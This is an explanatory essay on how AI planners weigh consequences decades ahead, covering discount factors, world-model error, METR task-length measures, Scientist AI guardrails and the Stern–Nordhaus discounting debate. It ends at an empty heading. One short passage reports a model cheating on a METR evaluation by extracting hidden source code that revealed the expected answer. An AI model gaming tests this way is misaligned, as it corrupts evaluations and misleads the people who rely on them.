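# Predicting the consequences of actions over decades: discounting, model error and templates in AI planning

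## What does it take to judge an action by its effects decades later?

An AI planner is a computer program that chooses among actions by predicting what would follow from each. Most planners look only a short way ahead. A chess program searches the next several moves, and a robot arm plans the next few seconds of its path. But some decisions matter mostly for their effects much later. To handle those, a planner needs a model of how the world responds, a rule for weighing distant outcomes against near ones, and some basis for trusting predictions that nobody can check for a generation.

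A dam makes a convenient case. The planner has to decide whether to build one across a river valley. The dam would stand for fifty years and the planner predicts one month at a time, so a single run through the dam's life chains 600 predictions. (To keep the count round, suppose that construction takes no time.)

The *state* is everything about the valley that affects what happens next, including the water level, the silt behind the wall, the number of people downstream, the price of electricity, and the law on who may draw water. An *action* is anything the planner can do in a given month, such as building the wall or opening a sluice. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The planner needs a policy because someone has to work the sluices for fifty years after the dam is built.

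A *world model* predicts the next state from the present state and an action. A *rollout* is a chain of these predictions in which each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the planner counts consequences, here 600 months. Whoever sets up the planner chooses that number, and a planner that stops counting at month 600 ignores the cost of tearing down a silted-up wall in month 601.

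Researchers use "world model" to mean several different things, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, tries to clear up the confusion. One of its requirements is that a useful world model predict how the environment changes when someone intervenes in it, not only which observations tend to occur together. This matters for the dam because a planner might see that valleys with dams have richer towns. That pattern may be perfectly reliable and still mislead the planner, since governments may have built dams where the towns were already rich.

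### The calculation

The planner starts from a proposed action, "build", and a policy for running the dam afterwards. It also needs a starting state, which it never has in full because nobody knows exactly how much sediment the river carries or what the farmers upstream intend. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* uses a standard framework for this, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible current states and updates it as observations arrive. The planner can draw its starting state, s₀, from that distribution.

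The planner then rolls the model forward. Given s₀ and "build", the model produces a probability for each possible state of the valley next month. The planner draws one of these states at random, calls it s₁, and repeats the procedure from there until it reaches s₆₀₀. Model errors can grow along this chain (compounding error), because the prediction for month 300 starts from the state the model produced for month 299, including any mistakes in it.

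Each predicted state gets a score, r(s), for how good or bad that month is: power delivered, floods avoided, fisheries lost, families moved. Putting all of that on one scale is hard, but it would be just as hard for a project lasting a year. What the fifty years add is the question of weights. The planner multiplies the score of month t by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which an outcome's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. The total for one rollout is

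G = γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + … + γ⁶⁰⁰·r(s₆₀₀)

A dam does some of its harm at once, when the valley floods, and some of its good over decades. The choice of the discount factor γ alone can therefore determine whether the dam seems worth building, and data about the river can't establish which γ is right.

Each rollout is one possible history, with its own droughts and elections, so the planner runs many and averages their totals to estimate what "build" is worth under the chosen policy. A *value function* gives the same kind of estimate for any state, namely the total weighted outcome expected from that state onward. A planner with a value function could stop each rollout at month 60 and add γ⁶⁰ times the value of the state it had reached, relying on the value function for the other 45 years.

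Finally, the planner repeats all this for the alternative and compares the two averages. Using more rollouts reduces the chance error in this comparison but doesn't correct errors in the model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1,000 rollouts with the dam average 900 points and 1,000 without it average 780, with a standard deviation of 200 in each set. The dam is ahead by 120 points, with a standard error of about 9. A million rollouts in each branch would reduce the standard error to about 0.3. But suppose the model leaves out a slow build-up of silt that in reality lowers the dam's score by 150 points. The true difference is then −30, so building the dam is a mistake, but more rollouts only make the planner's estimate of +120 more precise.

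An error distorts the comparison only if it depends on the action. If the model overestimates rainfall in a way that adds 40 points to both branches, the surplus cancels when the planner subtracts one from the other. An error about silt remains, because silt collects only if there is a wall to hold it.

### A future that nobody will observe

Forecasting the river's flow in fifty years is difficult, but someone can check the forecast by measuring the river when the time comes. The planner's claim is harder to check because it concerns the difference between the valley with the dam and the same valley without it, and only one of those will ever exist. Even after fifty years, the planner could observe only one of the two outcomes and would still have to estimate the other.

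*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes a causal account of harm, on which a decision harms a person if it causes harm to her, from a counterfactual account, on which it harms her if she would have been better off had the decision not been taken. The planner's subtraction follows the counterfactual account. The two accounts can give different answers about the dam. Suppose a family loses its house when the dam floods the valley, but the undammed river would have swept the house away ten years later. The dam caused a loss, but whether it left the family worse off over fifty years depends on a later flood that now never happens, which the planner can only estimate from its model.

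The comparison also needs a specific baseline, because "not building" could mean leaving the valley alone, spending the same money on a solar plant, or building the dam ten years later. In the invented numbers, the dam beat an untouched valley by 120 points, but it would lose by 50 to a solar plant that averages 950. So the planner has to predict what people would do instead of building the dam, which depends far more on politics and budgets than on water.

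The planner can propose a policy for the dam's sluices, but it can't bind the operators of 2060, who may run the dam for irrigation when the plan assumed electricity. Their behaviour therefore belongs in the world model, alongside the rain. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, challenges the usual picture of a world model as a kind of physics engine. He argues that unforeseen consequences of AI actions fall on the human social world as much as on the physical one, so a model meant to control those consequences has to cover both. That seems plainly right for a dam, but it makes planning harder, because water law may change over fifty years, unlike the river's physics.

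### Task length is a different quantity

In AI, "horizon" can also refer to the length of tasks a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes this "time horizon" for leading models, and headlines about it can give the impression that machines are already learning to predict far ahead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's founding paper on the subject, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success against human completion time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's o3, that point was around 110 minutes.

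The number measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI system works or how far ahead it can foresee the results of its work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An engineer might write the control program for the dam's sluices in sixteen hours, and that program could shape floods for fifty years. An AI that writes the same program has done a sixteen-hour task, whether or not it can predict any of those floods.

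In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks about 16 hours long or more, and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the alarm that followed, pointing out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the figure covers only software tasks, at a 50% success rate.

Newer figures are higher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Fifty years of full-time work, the span in the dam example, is about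 100,000 hours. That is some 2,500 times a forty-hour week, or a little over eleven doublings, which would take less than three and a half years if the trend continued. A model that reached that length could do a job that takes one person fifty years of labour, but it would have no more information about the valley's distant future than it had collected along the way.

The November update is less directly relevant to the dam. METR added tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on these than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The article links the gap to training. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding success, works well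 where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or very slow to confirm, as with a fifty-year dam.

Even checks that give quick results can mislead. METR (2026), summarizing its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The evaluators could detect the cheating, but nobody can yet inspect a plan's effects in the 2070s to see whether the plan only looked good.

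### Who proposes such systems

The best-known proposal for an AI that others would consult about consequences is the "Scientist AI", described by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would form many theories about the world from evidence, assign each a probability, and answer questions by giving several possible answers and their probabilities. It would not pursue goals in the world. One proposed use is as a guardrail on another AI. When that AI suggests an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action leads to unacceptable harm, and the guardrail would block it if that probability is too high. The proposal explicitly includes long-term harm.

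An earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), shows what the estimate could look like. Stripped of some notation, the probability that action a in state s does harm is

P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P(harm | s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each, the system multiplies the chance of arriving there by the chance that harm occurs there. This is one step of the dam calculation, with a yes-or-no harm in place of a score. To catch a collapse in month 400, the system must either chain the step 400 times or have a P(harm | s′) that already takes in everything that could follow from s′, which is a value function under another name. Used this way, the formula also lacks a baseline. It might give the dam a 3% chance of disaster and stop it, although the undammed river has a 10% chance of drowning the same town.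 The paper leaves the definition of harm open, so a user could put in a counterfactual one, but the guardrail would then have to simulate the undammed valley as well.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges a further weakness. When the model gives a scenario practically no probability, its estimates of what would follow from that scenario become undefined, and the paper suggests that the guardrail refuse such questions. That is sensible for predicting effects a week ahead. Over fifty years it might mean refusing many questions, because the world often reaches states that looked close to impossible half a century before.

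The proposers of Scientist AI envision the full system "in the long term". In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) assume a decent world model of this kind "for theoretical convenience" so that they can work out what a planner should maximise. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025), presented as a proof of concept, is closer to practice. It uses a language model's knowledge of which events tend to follow others to simulate how a piece of advice would play out in society, looks for bad outcomes, and uses them to improve the advice.

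Guardrails for language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating websites and other software, have also begun to use world models. One example is *DreamGuard* (2026), whose "long-horizon" risks emerge over several steps of an agent's interaction with its surroundings rather than over years. None of this work is a deployed system that ranks actions by their consequences decades away, though a company or a ministry could run one without publishing it. Computation would be an early obstacle. *DreamGuard* notes that looking ahead with a language model can be computationally demanding for each action checked, and the small comparison above, with 1,000 rollouts in each of two branches, already takes 1.2 million monthly predictions.

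## How much weight does a discount factor leave on distant outcomes?

In the dam calculation, a month t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the present one. Because these weights shrink geometrically, even a γ very close to 1 can leave almost no weight on the dam's later decades.

Suppose the dam loses 300 points when the valley floods and then brings 1 point a month for 600 months. Without discounting, the benefits total 600 points and the dam is worth building. With γ = 0.99 they total about 99 points, with fewer than 5 from the last twenty-five years, and the planner rejects the dam. With γ = 0.9975 they total about 310, slightly more than the 300 points lost, so the dam is just worth building.

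### The effective horizon

A planner's *effective horizon*, the usual measure of how far ahead it looks, is 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is the total discounted value of an endless stream of 1 point per step, S = 1 + γ + γ² + … Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the stream is worth 100 points, as much as 100 steps without discounting. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, works through γ = 0.95, where the effective horizon is 20 steps. A reward of 0.7 is then worth about 0.42 if it comes ten steps later and just over 0.004 if it comes a hundred steps later.

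The cut-off is gradual, because outcomes more than h steps away hold a share γʰ of the total weight. At h = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99, that share is still about 37%. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses the delay that splits the weight in half, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), or 69 steps at γ = 0.99. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), lets the user choose the share ε to ignore, and ignoring 1% at γ = 0.99 gives 459 steps. If each step is a month, these three horizons are about eight, six and thirty-eight years.

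### The length of a step

None of these horizons means anything in years until someone fixes the length of a step. Here is γ = 0.99 on three different clocks:

| Length of one step | Steps in fifty years | Weight left at year 50 | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 50 | about 60% | 100 years |
| Month | 600 | 0.24% | 8.3 years |
| Day | 18,250 | about 10⁻⁸⁰ | 100 days |

Suppose an engineer switches the dam planner from monthly to daily steps, perhaps to model floods better, and leaves γ at 0.99. This cuts the planner's effective horizon from eight years to about three months, even though the change doesn't look like a decision about how much the future matters.

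To keep the weights the same, the engineer has to raise the yearly factor to the power 1/n, where n is the number of steps in a year. A yearly factor of 0.97, which is a discount rate of 3%, becomes about 0.9975 per month or 0.99992 per day, and leaves about 22% of the weight at year 50. Rounding the daily factor to 0.9999 reduces the weight at year 50 to 16%.

### Why use a γ below 1?

One reason to discount is to keep totals finite. If a planner counts consequences forever, the totals for "build" and "don't build" may both be infinite, so it can't compare them. With γ below 1 and scores of at most 1 per step, no total can exceed 1/(1−γ). But the dam planner stops at month 600, so its totals are finite at any γ, including γ = 1.

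Another reason to discount is that it speeds up computation. Many algorithms start from a guess at the value function and improve it in repeated sweeps. Each sweep sets the value of a state to γ times the expected sum of the next state's score and the next state's current estimated value. Because the old estimate is multiplied by γ, each sweep shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Cutting the error to 1% takes up to 459 sweeps at γ = 0.99, and up to about 55,000 at the daily equivalent of 3% a year. This is a good reason for an engineer with limited computing power to lower γ, but it has no bearing on how much a flood in the 2070s matters.

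A γ below 1 can also reflect the chance that the process ends at each step. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that weighting rewards by γᵗ is appropriate if an agent survives each step with probability γ. Under this reading, γ = 0.99 per month means that the dam's life has a 1% chance of ending each month and lasts 100 months on average, which is a strange assumption for a dam built to last 600 months. Engineers also lower γ to limit the damage from an unreliable world model, and economists and philosophers have their own arguments for and against a discount rate.

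A planner can avoid using γ in several ways. One is to assume a finite lifetime, counting every month within it fully and ignoring later ones. Hutter accepts this when the lifetime is known, but notes that it usually isn't, because how long people let a system run depends on how well it performs. A dam's lifetime also depends on its performance, since nobody will tear it down in month 601 if it still works.

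An average-reward objective divides the total score by the number of steps and takes the limit as that number grows. It doesn't favor early months over late ones, but changing a finite number of terms doesn't alter an infinite average. The planner could therefore mismanage the dam for its entire fifty years without lowering its score, as long as it did well forever afterwards. Hutter proved that, for any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum, the long-run average equals the limit of the discounted value as the starting point moves later, whenever both limits exist. This result concerns only the limit, so it doesn't help the planner decide what to do with the dam now.

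*Universal Intelligence* avoids the need for discounting by limiting the total reward from an environment to 1 point. This works only because whoever assigns the points has already decided how to spread them over time.

A planner with no limit on how far ahead it looks can end up never collecting any reward. In Hutter's example, an agent that works √l days in a row may then take l days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days does best by working for 10 days and resting for 100. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The best day to stop working comes later as the lifetime grows, and with an infinite lifetime it never comes, so the agent works forever and earns nothing. Alternating two days of work with four days off would have given it a holiday on two-thirds of all days. A dam planner without a horizon could similarly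 leave the valley's money in the bank year after year, because it could always afford a bigger dam later.

### Other shapes of discounting

Geometric discounting, the γᵗ used so far, reduces the weight by the same percentage at every step. Researchers who study human choices often fit a *hyperbolic* curve instead, with weight 1/(1 + κt) at delay t, where κ sets the steepness. With κ = 0.1 per year, an outcome loses about 9% of its weight over the first year of delay but only 1.7% of what remains between years 49 and 50. It keeps half its weight at ten years and a sixth at fifty. The weights have an infinite sum, so totals over an endless future can be infinite unless the designer modifies the curve.

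Both curves require someone to choose a time scale, through γ or κ. *Universal Intelligence* considers a *near-harmonic* discount that seems to avoid this choice by replacing γᵗ with 1/t², where t counts from when the agent starts running rather than from the present. With a close variant that is easier to sum, 1/(t(t+1)), the weights from step k onward add up to 1/k, and those from step 2k onward add up to 1/(2k). An agent of age k therefore puts half of its remaining weight on the next k steps, so its effective horizon grows with its age. Legg and Hutter find this appealing partly because people of age k seldom plan their lives more than k years ahead.

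I̶t̶ suits the dam badly, however.

A planner that starts running in the month when someone proposes the dam has an age of one month, so it would put half its weight on that first month and about 0.17% on the second half of the dam's life. Giving it a fifty-year horizon would require setting its starting age to fifty years, which still means choosing a time scale.

Hutter favours a *universal* discount, 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the number t. Very large round numbers have short programs, so some extremely distant steps keep noticeable weight, and the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. No program can calculate K exactly, so this discount is more useful for theory than for practical planning.

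### Plans that reverse themselves

A discount scheme can also lead a planner to abandon its own plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) starts from the familiar finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later take $100 that day over $110 the next.

Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this. Let κ be 0.2 per day. Thirty days before the $100 is due, it is worth 100/(1 + 6) = 14.3 and the $110 is worth 110/(1 + 6.2) = 15.3, so waiting is better. On the day itself, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth only 110/1.2 = 91.7, so the agent's choice flips even though the amounts, the dates and its information are unchanged. Under geometric discounting, the comparison reduces to 100 against 110γ on both occasions, so the agent makes the same choice both times.

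Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly which schemes are safe from such reversals. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent deciding at time k gives to an outcome at time t. The scheme is *time consistent*, meaning that the agent sticks to its plans in every possible environment, exactly when for each k there is a constant αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

To stay consistent, the agent may rescale all its remaining weights as time passes, because that leaves the ranking of its options unchanged, but it may not change the proportions between the weights. If the weight depends only on the delay t − k, geometric discounting is the only consistent scheme, a result the economist Robert Strotz reached in the 1950s. Schemes that tie weights to fixed dates are also consistent, including a lifetime with a fixed end and the near-harmonic discount.

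A window that always covers the next H steps fails the test, and an agent that uses one can end up never collecting a reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. With a window of two steps, it plans to wait once and collect 2/3, but after waiting it faces the same kind of choice and waits again, indefinitely. A geometric agent with γ = 0.95 waits three steps and takes 4/5. Chess programs that search to a fixed depth also use a sliding window, but this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way. Dam maintenance might reward it. If clearing the silt always looks slightly cheaper next year, a planner with a sliding window could approve the dam based on rollouts in which it clears the silt, then put the job off every year.

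Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested agents with geometric and hyperbolic discounting in a small simulated world. At each step the agent could take 4 points or work towards 1,000 points that arrived only after six steps of effort. Geometric agents with γ of 0.4 or less took the small reward throughout and earned 792 points in 200 steps, while those with γ of 0.6 or more earned 33,000. All of them kept to their plans. At one of the eleven hyperbolic settings, the agent planned to take the small reward once more and then begin the long effort, but it made the same plan at all 200 steps and also finished with 792 points. The other ten settings produced no reversals, so an inconsistent discounting scheme can pass many tests before a particular arrangement of rewards exposes it.

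Slightly inconsistent discounting does little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss is at most about the sum of the changes in the weights from one step to the next, which is small for a rounding error in γ. An agent that knows its weights will change more drastically can treat its later choices as the moves of other players in a game. It works out what it would do at each later step, then picks the best first move given those choices. This keeps the agent from making plans it won't carry out, but the game can have several solutions with different payoffs, which Lattimore and Hutter count as another reason to use a consistent scheme from the start.

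### How language models trade money against delay

Designers set the discount factor in the planners above. A language model has no such setting, so researchers have tried to infer its discount factor from its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a curve to the choices and found the later sum at which the model was equally likely to pick either option. If that sum is $2,000 at 36 months, money 36 months away has a weight of one half. They then fitted exponential (geometric) and hyperbolic curves to these weights, excluding from the main analysis models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

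The hyperbolic curve closely fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the exponential one fitted poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value, but the shape of the curve doesn't establish that, because a steep hyperbola can leave very little weight after a few years. The data also don't extend far enough to show how much weight remains after fifty years. If a hyperbolic and an exponential curve both give a weight of one half at five years, the hyperbolic curve gives 9% at fifty years and the exponential curve 0.1%, so the estimate for the dam's last year would depend almost entirely on the choice of formula.

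Other measurements disagree about whether models are more or less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated discount rates of around 200% a year for GPT-3.5, at which a dollar a year away is worth 33 cents, and the rate varied with the language of the question. *LLM economicus?* (2024) included delays of up to fifty years, and every model it tested discounted more steeply than humans. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. Both the models and the questionnaires changed between these studies, so it's hard to know how much of the difference comes from the models.

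In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models, including several trained to reason at length, didn't respond consistently to the size of the premium for waiting and the length of the wait. A discount rate fitted to such inconsistent choices is a poor guide to what the model will choose next.

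Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave thirty models a test with a right answer. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. Qwen3-4B, their main test model, still picked the ten-year option about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. A group of leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time. Some smaller Claude models in that group relied on a simple either-or rule that failed at longer horizons.

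Researchers can shift these choices toward the short term or the long term. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector to Qwen3-4B's activations and raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4 times, though a stronger push degraded the text. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports that a direction learned from short-term and long-term answers written in words carries over to advice for a user choosing between money now and money later.

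A patient answer on any of these tests doesn't show that a model has a planning horizon of decades. Money is a special case because its owner can invest it. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to about $1,276 in five years, so even someone who cares deeply about the distant future should take it over $1,200 in five years. The answers may also repeat descriptions of such experiments in the model's training data. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a transcript in which a model, asked to explain its switch from the sooner to the later sum, described it as a common human pattern and named hyperbolic discounting. This explanation is weak evidence of what caused the switch, but it shows that the model has learned the textbook result.

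The larger difficulty is that the experimenter tells the model how much money will arrive and when, so the model can choose $300,000 in ten years without predicting anything about those ten years. The dam planner has to predict what the valley will be like in year forty before applying any discount factor.

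## Are there good reasons to discount outcomes that fall on later generations?

Someone who impatiently takes $100 today over $110 next month gives up only her own money. The dam planner is choosing for other people, many of whom don't exist yet, so it needs a better reason than impatience to give a flood in the 2070s less weight than the same flood next year.

Economists and philosophers have put forward four reasons to discount outcomes that fall on later generations. Later people may be richer, so an extra dollar would do less for them. There may be nobody left to receive the benefit. Money spent now on a project for later generations could have earned a return elsewhere. And some people hold that welfare counts for less simply because it comes later, which economists call *pure time preference*. A planner can try to predict incomes, survival and investment returns, but pure time preference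 is a moral claim.

### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula for a discount rate combines pure time preference with wealth. It grew out of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate for consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, measured in inflation-adjusted money. The rate of pure time preference is δ, the yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

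To derive the rule, suppose that an extra dollar does good in proportion to c^(−η) for a person who consumes c. After t years of growth, c is e^(gt) times larger, so the dollar does e^(−ηgt) times as much good as it would today. Pure time preference multiplies this by a further e^(−δt). The product, e^(−(δ+ηg)t), is a weight that shrinks at the rate δ + ηg. (Economists usually apply a yearly rate by dividing by 1 + r, so 3% leaves 22.8% of the weight at year 50, slightly more than a yearly factor of 0.97 does. The figures below follow the economists.)

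The wealth term depends on whose wealth the planner considers. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent review for the UK Treasury, recommended an η of 1.25 and a growth rate of 1.5% a year. At those values, the average Briton would consume about 2.1 times as much in fifty years, and an extra pound would do them 39% as much good as it does today. But if the dam mainly helps people who will then consume half the average, they will be about as well off as the average person is now, so their wealth gives the planner almost no reason to discount. If consumption shrinks, g is negative and the term gives later outcomes more weight.

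### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government that called for strong and early cuts in emissions. The Yale economist William Nordhaus objected, in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), that this conclusion rested largely on an extremely low discount rate. Here are Stern's parameters beside those of Nordhaus's own climate model of the time:

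| | δ | η | g | r | Weight left after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 50% | 25% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | 5.5% | 7% | 0.5% |

The dam loses 300 points at the start and then brings 1 point a month for fifty years. Those benefits are worth 432 points at Stern's discount rate and 208 at Nordhaus's, so a planner would build the dam at Stern's rate but not at Nordhaus's.

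Philosophers have written mostly about δ, but η accounts for more of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates. If Nordhaus used Stern's δ, his rate would still be 4.1%, and an outcome 50 years away would get 13% of the weight of the same outcome today. If Stern used Nordhaus's η, his rate would rise to 2.7%, and the weight at year 50 would fall from 50% to 26%.

A choice of η also implies a view about inequality today. Anyone who discounts the future with an η of 2, because later people will be richer, should also count an extra dollar four times as much when it goes to someone half as rich. A government that discounts this way but ignores income when it compensates displaced farmers is inconsistent. Freeman and Groom recommend a single value of 1.25 for both discounting and income weighting, which gives a person with half the income about 2.4 times the weight.

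### Does lateness matter in itself?

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments against earlier ones and blamed the practice on weak imagination. Henry Sidgwick had argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from a universal point of view, when someone lives can't affect the value of her happiness. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit ask the reader to imagine dying of cancer at twenty-one because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh about 440 million deaths today.

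Nobody in ancient Egypt could have foreseen such a death, so a defender of discounting can answer that the case never comes up. But that answer is about prediction. If Cleopatra had somehow known, the two thousand years' delay would have been a poor reason to discount the death.

Nordhaus defends his parameters by arguing that an analyst shouldn't replace the public's preferences with her own ethics, so he set them to match the returns people actually earn on capital. But a rate of return doesn't identify δ. With growth of 2%, a return of 5.5% fits a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2 as well as it fits a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7. Savings data also come from people providing mostly for themselves and their families, and nobody born in 2070 has had a part in those decisions. Freeman and Groom found few good estimates of what people want for society as a whole, and kept the Treasury's δ of 0.5% partly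 on the basis of expert opinion.

Special obligations might also justify some discounting. Parents may put their children ahead of strangers, so perhaps a generation may put its children ahead of its remote descendants. Cowen and Parfit accept part of this argument. But a discount factor shrinks towards zero over time, and concern for strangers doesn't fall that far however distant they are. A duty to favour one's own family is also a reason to give them more help, but it doesn't permit anyone to harm strangers. If the dam is likely to collapse on a town in year 45, the planner can't excuse the deaths by saying that the victims haven't been born yet.

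The most serious argument for pure time preference is that, without it, people could have to sacrifice too much for later generations. Suppose that capital earns 4% a year and produces all income. By the Ramsey rule, consumption should grow at g = (4% − δ)/η, where δ is the rate of pure time preference. Capital has to grow at the same rate, so people must save a share g/4% of their income. With Stern's δ of 0.1% and η of 1, that share is 97.5%, which the economist Partha Dasgupta used in 2007 as an objection to Stern. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded from similar results that each generation may give itself some priority.

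Pure time preference is a weak remedy for high savings rates. Raising δ to 1.5% still leaves a savings rate of 62.5%, while keeping δ at 0.1% and raising η to 3 lowers it to 32.5%. Allowing for technical progress would lower it further, because later people would be richer even if no one saved for them.

Nordhaus gave a stranger example, in which climate change permanently lowers consumption by 0.1%, starting in 2200. On Stern's parameters, it would be worth giving up 56% of one year's consumption now to prevent this. Because η is 1, a given percentage loss counts the same however rich people are, so growth doesn't affect the result. The weights on all years from 200 years from now onward add up to e^(−0.2)/0.001, or about 819 years' worth. Multiplying by 0.1% gives a loss of 0.82 on a logarithmic scale, and 1 − e^(−0.82) is 56%. Half of the total comes from losses almost 900 years away or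 more, so the example depends as much on an absurdly confident forecast as on a low δ.

Cowen and Parfit reply to all such cases that if there is a limit to what one generation must give up, the planner should apply that limit directly. A discount rate would also excuse people from preventing an enormous later harm through a trivial sacrifice, which no argument about excessive sacrifice supports. This seems right, and it leaves little reason for pure time preference.

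### The chance that nobody will be there

Stern discounts future welfare by 0.1% a year to account for the chance that humanity dies out. At that level of risk, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century. Stern agreed with Ramsey that welfare should not count for less merely because it comes later. The risk of extinction is a sound reason to discount, because there may be nobody alive to receive a later benefit, but it justifies discounting only by as much as the risk itself.

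The UK's former discount rate of 3.5% included 1% for catastrophic risk, 0.5% for pure time preference and 2% for rising wealth. The Treasury did not mean the 1% as a yearly chance of extinction, which would give humanity about a 37% chance of lasting the century. Freeman and Groom point out that the 1% combined existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts.

They recommend keeping the 1% for an unrelated reason. A typical public project brings the largest benefits when society is already prosperous and needs them least, so its benefits are worth somewhat less than their average suggests. The opposite is true of programmes that help most in a disaster, such as pandemic preparation, so the review replaces the 1% with −0.5% for them. It also lowers the rate for every project by half a percentage point to allow for rare economic disasters. The risk of extinction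 raises the rate because nobody would be left to benefit, but the risk of a disaster that leaves survivors poor lowers it because any benefits would be worth more to them.

If a planner's world model already includes rollouts that end in collapse and score nothing afterwards, adding a survival term to γ counts the same risk twice. For a 1% yearly hazard, this would cut the weight at year 100 from 37% to 14%. A fixed γ also assigns the same chance of survival to "build" and "don't build". If the dam itself could wipe out the town below it, the world model has to account for that difference.

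### Returns on other investments

At 5% a year, $87,000 grows to $1 million in fifty years. Cowen and Parfit argue that a $1 million harm in year 50 therefore matters only as much as $87,000 today if somebody actually sets the money aside and pays it to those harmed, and if money can make good the harm. The return is a reason to compare the dam with the investment, which the planner can do by running separate rollouts for the investment.

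Governments have often based the discount rate on the return on investment instead. HM Treasury did so until 2003, when it switched to a rate based on the Ramsey rule. The choice of method currently makes little difference in Britain, at least before any allowance for risk. Freeman and Groom's version of the rule gives 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%, and inflation-protected government bonds yielded slightly over 2% in June 2026. The review chose 2% and added its 1% for risk, for a total of 3%.

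### When the rate itself is uncertain

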